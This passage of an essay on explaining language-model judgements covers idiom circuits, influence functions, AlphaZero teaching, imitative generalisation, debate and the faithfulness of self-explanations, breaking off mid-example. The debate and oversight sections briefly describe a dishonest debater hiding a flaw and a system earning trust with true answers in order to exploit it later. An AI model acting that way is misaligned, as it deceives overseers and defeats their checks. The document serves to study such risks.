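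The model's handling of context is more like a rule. It retrieves "died" early and later attention can correct it, which resembles one of Reiter's default rules, where a conclusion holds unless there is an exception. However, the two meanings compete by degrees, whereas a default rule either applies or doesn't. Nobody has found a part of the model that checks for a real bucket. The experiments identify the layers where the context has its effect, but not which features of the context matter. An engineer therefore couldn't read the exceptions from the circuit the way a physician could read the conditions in MYCIN's rules.

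Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people work out an idiom's literal meaning before its figurative one. The Llama results resemble theories in which both meanings are available at once, but they can't settle the dispute because a layer in a network isn't equivalent to a moment in a person's reading.

### What the circuits leave out

The most important step, in which the model turns a representation of kicking a container into a representation of dying, is still unexplained. Gomes traced how information from "kicked" reaches "bucket", but deliberately left out how the model then processes the combined information at "bucket", which he considers crucial. Oh and colleagues found that this step needs early MLP blocks, but they did not examine what the individual neurons compute, and a single such block in Llama 3.2-1B contains 8,192 of them.

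The methods also have weaknesses. Oh and colleagues warn that knockouts and patching can put a model into states that never arise in normal use, so its behaviour afterwards may be misleading. Gomes had to use some judgement in choosing how large an effect must be to count. He also removed further heads from his diagrams to make them easier to read, and notes that these simplified circuits don't generally reproduce the full model's behaviour. The models in both studies are much smaller than current ones, which may handle idioms differently.

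No experiment on the network could explain why "kicked the bucket" means "died" in English. If English speakers had used it to mean "lost his temper", the same heads could presumably have retrieved that meaning. A complete explanation of the model's reading therefore needs some history of English as well as a description of the network.

### Idioms in eighteen languages

If larger models also retrieve the figurative meaning by default, they should make more mistakes with literal uses. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a test of 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers collected the idioms, and most came with both a literal and a figurative context. Each model read a sentence or a short conversation and chose the phrase's meaning from four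 options, so guessing would score 25%.

The researchers grouped the languages by how much digital text and institutional support each has. The high-resource group consists of Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The low-resource group has twelve languages, including Yoruba, Tamil and Kazakh.

| Languages | Use of the idiom | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Figurative | 97.0% | 98.6% | 76.0% |
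| High-resource | Literal | 35.2% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Medium-resource | Figurative | 97.2% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| Medium-resource | Literal | 76.8% | 72.1% | 55.2% |
| Low-resource | Figurative | 86.7% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| Low-resource | Literal | 58.9% | 52.9% | 44.5% |

The average score for figurative uses falls as languages become scarcer online, as we'd expect if models have to learn each idiom from examples. On literal uses, however, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the high-resource languages, where they knew the figurative meanings best.

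Almheiri and colleagues also asked the models what each phrase meant without context. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers favored the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older open model, showed almost no preference and scored highest of the nine on literal uses, with 64%. A strong default to the figurative meaning seems to help with figurative uses and hurt with literal ones. This fits the mechanism in Llama 3.2-1B, although nobody has traced the circuits in these larger models.

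Part of the literal gap may come from the test itself. The question was "What does the phrase mean?", and a reader who has just seen a literal use might reasonably answer with the idiom's usual meaning. The researchers also wrote the answer options for the conversations, so some fit the separate sentences poorly, especially in Japanese. But native speakers of nine of the languages averaged 94% on the same test for a sample of the idioms, while the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%, so the wording can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

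### Could the method explain the birthday cake?

A researcher could run a similar experiment for the cake. The text might describe the kitchen, quote the host's "eat anything you like", and end with "so the guest helped herself to the". The researcher would then compare the probabilities the model gives to "cake" and "olives". A second version would be identical except that the birthday girl has already blown out the candles. By copying activations from one version to the other, the researcher could find where the information about the candles enters the judgement and which layers use it.

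The result would cover only the candles. Patching reveals the parts of the model that respond to the difference between two texts, so the researcher would need another pair of texts for the "help yourself" card, another for the friends due at six, and so on. In the idiom study, the researchers knew where to look because every example contained a fixed phrase. The cake example has no such phrase, and the judgement depends on what the host wants, which the model has to infer from details anywhere in the text.

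Circuit studies have begun to trace inferences of this kind. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 70 billion weights stories in which two characters each put a drink into a container, sometimes without seeing what the other did. Using patching, they found that the model marks which character, container and drink belong together, then retrieves that information when asked what a character believes. A guest must also keep track of what the host has in mind, although the host's plans for a cake are much less explicit than the facts in these stories.

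Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they described a pregnant patient's symptoms without naming a disease and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Activations representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, appeared before the model answered and led to the symptom it suggested. "The host is saving the cake" could be a similar unstated intermediate conclusion. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No published study has yet traced how a model judges what a host's offer leaves out.

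### Neurons with readable jobs

The missing step inside the MLP blocks would be easier to explain if individual neurons were understandable. Many researchers had given up on understanding them, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that those researchers were wrong. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

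The best-known confusing neuron, from an image-recognition model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share. He also describes neurons that respond to a wider range of inputs as training continues. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

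Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages. If a neuron responded to both "kick the bucket" and the French "casser sa pipe" (literally "to break one's pipe"), one researcher might record a single job, "idioms for dying", and another might record two.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated texts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

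Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. If idioms work similarly, the meaning "died" may be spread over understandable neurons for death, old age and informal speech. But they tested facts, and nobody has yet repeated the idiom experiments at the level of neurons.

### Correct, but too long to read

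*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a version of Qwen with 35 billion weights. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also set the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the MLP neurons to zero for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An explanation might therefore be able to leave out most neurons.

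The number of neurons that remain is still enormous. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons various models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, a description of what the largest model does at a single token would run to nearly three million words, which is too long for anyone to read in full, even if every neuron were understandable.

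This figure overstates the problem for a single judgement, because those neurons also handle grammar, style and everything else that goes into predicting the next word. An explanation of why the model read "kicked the bucket" as "died" would need only the neurons that affected that reading. The same post cites earlier work by the research organisation Transluce showing that neuron circuits can be small and faithful.

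Researchers disagree about how much they already understand. Christopher Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to the news report, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Two leading groups have turned to more limited aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey's main reason is urgency, since developers already need to investigate why models misbehave and to detect reasoning that the models don't write down.

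A short explanation of how a language model reads "kicked the bucket" is already possible. Early attention heads connect "kicked" with "bucket", early MLP blocks supply the meaning "died", and later attention can correct that meaning if the context suggests a literal kick. The explanation is short because each of its parts is large. Dividing an MLP block into its thousands of neurons would make the explanation more exact, but someone would then have to decide which neurons to leave out.

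## Explanation by example, and whether the judgement can be taught

A mother teaching her son when to leave a cake alone will probably show him cases rather than list criteria: the cake with the candles is for after the singing, but the half a sponge on the counter is left over from yesterday and he can have some. People pass on many skills this way, including most of what medical students learn at the bedside. The explanation has worked if the learner then judges new cases correctly, even if neither teacher nor learner can say what the cases had in common.

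Examples could help someone understand a model's judgement in two ways. The texts the model learned from might show where the judgement came from, and a well-chosen set of cases might teach a person to make the same judgement.

### Where the idiom came from

"He kicked the bucket" means "he died" only because English speakers use it that way. A 1785 slang dictionary defines the phrase as "to die", but its origin is unsettled. An 1823 slang dictionary tells of a man called Bolsover who hanged himself by standing on a pail and kicking it away. The *Oxford English Dictionary* favours a different origin, in which slaughtered pigs kicked against the beam they hung from, "bucket" being an old word for a beam.

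A model interprets the phrase that way partly because its training data includes text written by English speakers. This historical part of the explanation applies equally to every model that has learned English. A more informative explanation would identify the texts that led to this interpretation.

Those texts need not all contain the phrase. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested models on the meanings of idioms in six languages. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96% of the English idioms it had memorised, but also for 90% of the others. It may have been trained on many of the others without being able to complete them, and the words of some idioms hint at their meaning. The words of "kick the bucket" hint at very little, so a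 model presumably has to learn the meaning from texts that use or define the idiom.

### Estimating what one text contributed

The obvious way to measure a text's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every text would mean training a large model billions of times. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics to modern neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In its usual form, the influence of a training text *z* on a query *q* is:

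influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query, *q*, might be "He kicked the bucket" followed by a statement that he died. *L* is the model's error, measured as in training, and ∇L(z) lists how fast the error on *z* changes with each weight. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of *H* estimates the direction in which the weights would move if *z* had been left out of training. Multiplying the result by ∇L(q) estimates how that movement would change the error on the query.

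Suppose a model has only two weights, which don't interact, and 1,000 training texts. The curvature is 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The query has slopes of 2 and 0, so only the first weight matters. An obituary that uses the idiom has slopes of 3 and 1. Dividing these by the curvatures gives 1.5 and 1, so the obituary's influence is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3. Removing it would raise the error on the query by about 3/1,000, or 0.003. A recipe with slopes of 0 and 4 has no influence. A story about a real bucket, with slopes of −2 and 1, has an influence of −2, so removing it would make the model slightly more confident that the man died.

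The formula assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, but developers usually stop training large networks before that. Even an exact answer might not be very informative. Removing one obituary changes almost nothing if a thousand others remain, although removing all of them might change a lot. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same texts can differ by more than the effect of a single text.

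A real model's Hessian is also far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, and found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. A glossary that put "died" before "kicked the bucket" might therefore contribute little when a model has to get from the phrase to the meaning. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, partly because a change in the weights doesn't always produce a matching change in behaviour. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found only a weak match between the estimates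 and what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the texts.

### Influential texts about something else

The texts with the most influence are often not the ones a person would pick out as evidence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared an influence method called TrackStar with ordinary keyword search across all 365 million passages that a model with 8 billion weights had learned from. Keyword search placed a passage that stated the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts tested, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages, compared with 0.83 for those from the keyword search.

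Some of TrackStar's choices are easy to understand. When the question was which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, its top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the question was the native language of a man with a Dutch name, its top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other choices seem to be noise, such as a podcast about comics for the question of where Cadillac began. The influential passages stated the facts more often in larger models and later in training, so the mismatch may be smaller in current models.

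In these results, a passage without the fact could be real evidence or a mistake by the method. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, controlled for this by training small models. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences containing the pattern. They then took examples that only the first model got right and checked whether influence methods pointed to the sentences missing from the second model's training text.

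The success rate depended heavily on the pattern. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for examples like "There are few cars" contained the pattern. For examples like "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, though it was considerably higher in models trained on less text. Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" would be. For facts, at most 35% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With the most consistent method overall, about two-thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

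Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that such loosely related sentences can matter more than direct examples. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, including the one that makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves." For each pattern, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the training text, and trained new models without them.

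Removing the indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This was true for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Five of the patterns were common enough for the researchers to remove 60,000 direct examples instead, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. The models were small, and the largest drops came mostly from patterns they had not learned well in the first place. Still, retraining is much stronger evidence than an influence score alone.

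If the birthday cake judgement works the same way, it may come mainly from thousands of sentences about wedding toasts, unopened presents and children in trouble for picking at the icing, rather than from texts about guests and uncut cakes. Someone who read all those sentences would see that the model had plenty of material, but might still be unable to tell what it had learned from them.

### Finding the same words

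A much simpler tool searches a model's training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The software sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It takes about four and a half seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens for the longest word-for-word matches with an answer. When a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, for example, OLMoTrace matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

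Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. The model might have written the same line without that piece of fan fiction. The tool can also miss a real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool often failed to rank the true source of a longer piece of code first after the variables were renamed. OLMoTrace could quickly confirm that the training data contains "kicked the bucket", but the cake judgement has no fixed wording to search for.

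Even a perfect list of influential texts would not show how the model reached its judgement. The vision model that recognised horses by a watermark learned to do so from pictures of horses. Those pictures would probably have had the most influence whether the model had learned the shape of a horse or the watermark. An engineer who looked through them might have noticed the watermark, so such a list is a good place to start. To find out whether the model used the watermark, the engineer would still have to remove it from a picture and see whether the answer changed.

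### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers the best evidence so far that people can learn a machine's unstated judgement from chosen examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

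They represented each idea as a list of numbers, *v*. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many ways in which the game could continue. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) with those along a worse one (z⁻), and looked for the simplest *v* that met this condition at every step *t*:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

The idea had to be present at least as strongly in the good continuation as in the bad one. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

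The researchers tested whether each list was useful for teaching. They collected positions that illustrated the list, trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and kept the list only if that version then chose better moves in the other positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the lists. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remaining lists because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

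Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, usually four for each idea. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
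| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Of the 13 ideas, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of an idea, and the researchers found the ideas hard to describe. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The researchers could best summarise the idea as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages. That summary is too vague for a player to know when to apply it, but after studying four examples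 the grandmaster improved from zero correct answers out of four to two.

The study was small and had no comparison group that spent the same time on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last round, or from expecting the answers to be surprising. The researchers did make this comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions that illustrated an idea than from random ones. The grandmasters were unusually well prepared but still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time, so ordinary players might learn nothing from the same positions.

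Some of a machine's judgements may be further from human ideas than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another strong chess network represented familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

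A learner taught by example may also be no better than the teacher at explaining the judgement. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas can use it but may be unable to state it, in which case nobody else can check it for mistakes. An auditor who learned a model's judgements about cakes this way would have to explain their own intuition as well as the model's.

### Huskies on snow

Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. If every cake in the boy's lessons had been a birthday cake with candles, he might conclude that candles make a cake untouchable, even after the party. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method that would use people's sense of what is plausible to choose between such lessons. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, described a simplified version called imitative generalisation.

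In Barnes's example, people have to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. In the correctly labelled set they are given, every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the set they need to label, some huskies are on grass. A network that learns from the first set might adopt the rule that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the labelled photographs just as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. People find the second rule much more believable, even if they have never seen a husky.

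Imitative generalisation searches for the hypothesis *z* with the highest total score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how credible people find the hypothesis *z* before they see the data. For each labelled photograph *x*, p(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepted *z* would assign to the correct label *y*.

Suppose each hypothesis leads people to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 labelled photographs. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −105.4 for both hypotheses. If people give the fluffy-dog hypothesis a prior of one in a hundred and the white-pixel hypothesis one in a million, adding the log priors brings the scores to −110.0 and −119.2, so the fluffy-dog hypothesis wins. But if the white-pixel hypothesis led people to give the correct labels a probability of 0.91, its score would be −108.1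 and it would win, even though people found it ten thousand times less credible. The method therefore protects against a foolish hypothesis that fits the data equally well, but not necessarily against one that fits slightly better.

People could not score every hypothesis against every photograph, so models would learn to imitate their scores and do most of the searching. People would then use the winning hypothesis to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model would learn to label the rest as they did. Each model would only have to imitate people on data like its training data, while people would take the risky step of generalizing from photographs with snow to photographs with grass.

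A developer could instead train a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that sound wrong, but nothing in that training would make the explanations match how the model actually made its predictions. In imitative generalisation, the explanation is a hypothesis that scores well only if people can predict the labels from it. This is close to the test of whether a judgement is articulable, and the method would fail where examples can teach people much more than criteria can.

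Barnes herself noted that it is probably much harder to describe a dog breed than to show someone a few pictures of it, and that features people look for deliberately may not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition. Diagrams might help. Others doubted that human priors are good enough, since people misjudge even fairly simple claims, which is one reason they need science. The reply was that people can get help setting their priors, and can adopt the network's priors if they come to trust those more than their own.

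Barnes's more ambitious suggestion was to make *z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could then label a photograph by checking whether the network had detected a tail and a fluffy coat, without doing arithmetic on pixels. But the notes could be wrong. A network that detects snow would fit the labelled photographs just as well if someone had marked its snow detector "husky". People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector did not depend on ears or fur, and give that hypothesis a low prior.

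Christiano later thought that *z* would have to follow the structure of the trained network. Finding *z* would then be much like explaining the network's mechanism, with the same difficulty that a full description is too long to read. Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

People may be unable to follow some judgements, with or without notes. The standard example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the numbers on each side of a certain house have the same sum. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

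It is easy to check that he was right. If the street has *m* houses and the special one is number *n*, the two totals are equal when n² = m(m + 1)/2. Writing x = 2m + 1 and y = 2n turns this into:

x² − 2y² = 1

Mathematicians call this a Pell equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2. One solution is x = 577 and y = 408, which gives a street of 288 houses and house number 204.

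Alex Zhu used the example of Ramanujan to question another of Christiano's ideas. Christiano had imagined an overseer who answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of herself, each of whom can do the same. He hoped such an overseer could learn everything relevant that an AI system knew. Zhu doubted that any number of explicit verbal steps would reproduce Ramanujan's insights. Later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's results, but as far as Zhu knew, none had reasoned the way Ramanujan did.

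The flashes of insight may be partly legend. One mathematically trained reader replied that an expert could spot the Pell equation within a minute, and that continued fractions were among Ramanujan's main subjects. Bruce Berndt, who worked through the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan thought out every step. In the best-known story, Ramanujan remarks from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written this in a notebook years earlier. If so, his intuitions came from long practice, and an overseer might be able to reconstruct them. But the notebooks mostly record results, so she would have to work out many of the steps again.

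Wei Dai objected that this might take too much effort. Christiano had assumed that an overseer would need only a fixed multiple of the effort the system itself used. Wei Dai thought that untangling an opaque algorithm might require new theories to explain why it worked, and that the effort could easily grow much faster than the algorithm. If the effort grew with the square of the system's size, for instance, a system a thousand times larger would take a million times as much to understand. Wei Dai also suspected that an overseer who understood everything a model did, and corrected it a little at a time, would in effect be programming it by hand. Developers who skipped this work would build stronger systems sooner.

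One reply was to fix a budget and treat any computation the overseer cannot understand within it as unsafe. This limits the resources spent on oversight, but it could mean rejecting the insights that make a system valuable.

Another reply was that the overseer doesn't always need to understand an intuition, because she can rely on it if it has worked before. If Ramanujan's hunches about theorems keep turning out to be provable, she can trust the next one. She has to know more if the same source also makes claims that nobody can check. A system might give true answers only to earn her trust and exploit it later. Its record would look the same as an honest system's until then, so she would need to know what was happening inside it.

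On this view, people can use a model's interpretation of "he kicked the bucket" without reconstructing how the model reached it, because any English speaker can check whether the interpretation is right.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI when no one can check an answer directly. The overseer asks for an argument and has a second system look for mistakes. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. The debaters repeat this with the challenged claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

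In 2020, Barnes described a serious weakness of this method, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide its argument so that only one of the smaller claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Suppose it claims a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test may show the opponent that the number is not prime, but finding a factor can take far longer. The opponent then knows that the argument is wrong but can't point to the mistake. If it picks a range at random, it will probably pick one where the claim is true, and lose.

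Breaking an intuitive judgement into steps could go wrong in the same way. Each step might look reasonable to the overseer and to an honest critic even though at least one contains an error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks up the claim, but the second, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false part. The prover then chooses a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator could give each of the hundred claims a probability of 99%. Neither debater can tell the false claim from the rest, so the prover can't easily show that any of these probabilities is wrong. But together they imply that, on average, one of the hundred claims is false, which is enough to discredit the argument.

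An honest debater can provably win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A guest's argument for leaving the cake would probably qualify, because it rests on a few strong signs, such as the unlit candles and the friends due at six. An argument that needs ten thousand steps to all be true would not qualify, because even if each step independently had a probability of 99.99%, they would all be true only about 37% of the time.

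## The model's own account of its judgement

An overseer who has no time for a debate can ask the model why it left the birthday cake alone. Within seconds it might reply that the candles are still unlit and that the host will want everyone to see the cake whole. Anyone can ask, even without access to the weights, and the answer comes in ordinary English. But the model generates this answer one token at a time, like any other text, and the answer may or may not describe what led to the judgement.

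### Faithful and plausible accounts

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the judgement. If the model that merely associates "birthday cake" with "don't touch" cites the unlit candles, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If it cites the words "birthday cake" instead, its explanation is faithful, though few people would accept it as a good reason.

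Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing the explanations with human-written ones. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that ratings depend on who gives them. A lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor spots the mistake in it. People also explain the same decision in different ways, so a good explanation can score badly only because it differs from the one used for comparison.

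Faithfulness is harder to measure because the tester needs independent evidence of what the judgement depended on. Most testers get this evidence by changing whatever the model cites, such as the unlit candles, and checking whether the answer changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests work well on language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the candles. The tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose the candles are unlit and twenty friends are due at six, and either fact would be enough to protect the cake. Removing either fact alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but ten circumstances would require 1,024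 versions of the scenario.

### What people say about their own choices

People's accounts of their own judgements have similar faults. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

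In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising pairs like "ocean–moon" raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They could still recall the word pairs but almost never mentioned them.

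People also named causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students whose version omitted the description predicted almost the same effects as the others reported.

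Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such results that people usually explain their judgements by applying a theory about what would normally cause such judgements, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. Often everyone around them shares the theory. Their account is right if the real cause is conspicuous and is something people expect to matter. A correct account is therefore weak evidence of introspection, since an outsider with the same theory could have given it.

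They acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more, with position only deciding a close choice. The experiments also did not rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for instance if someone trained them and interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

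Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that some studies by Nisbett and his associates used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as data, including what people say while working on a problem.

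A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing, because introspection is aimed at the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings was a cause of that process. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and settled on one without knowing what made her prefer it. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the cause, such as a manager asking why customers prefer the pair on the right.

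### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment detected the influence of position only by comparing many shoppers. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals explaining a choice they hadn't made. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, and asked why she had chosen it. Participants often didn't notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. If someone praised a feature that only the rejected face had, that feature could not be why she had picked the other one.

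The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but no research programme was pursuing. In a later experiment, people tasted or smelled two products and explained their preference after the researchers had secretly swapped the samples. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

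Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants still miss the swaps when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

The experiments do not show how often people invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. But the explanations for swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart by how they sounded.

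### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a model's account with its activations, which psychologists cannot do with shoppers. The clearest mismatch so far comes from the Anthropic study that traced the pre-eclampsia diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in March 2025. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once:

- One path works with rough sizes. It treats the sum as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrives at something near 92.
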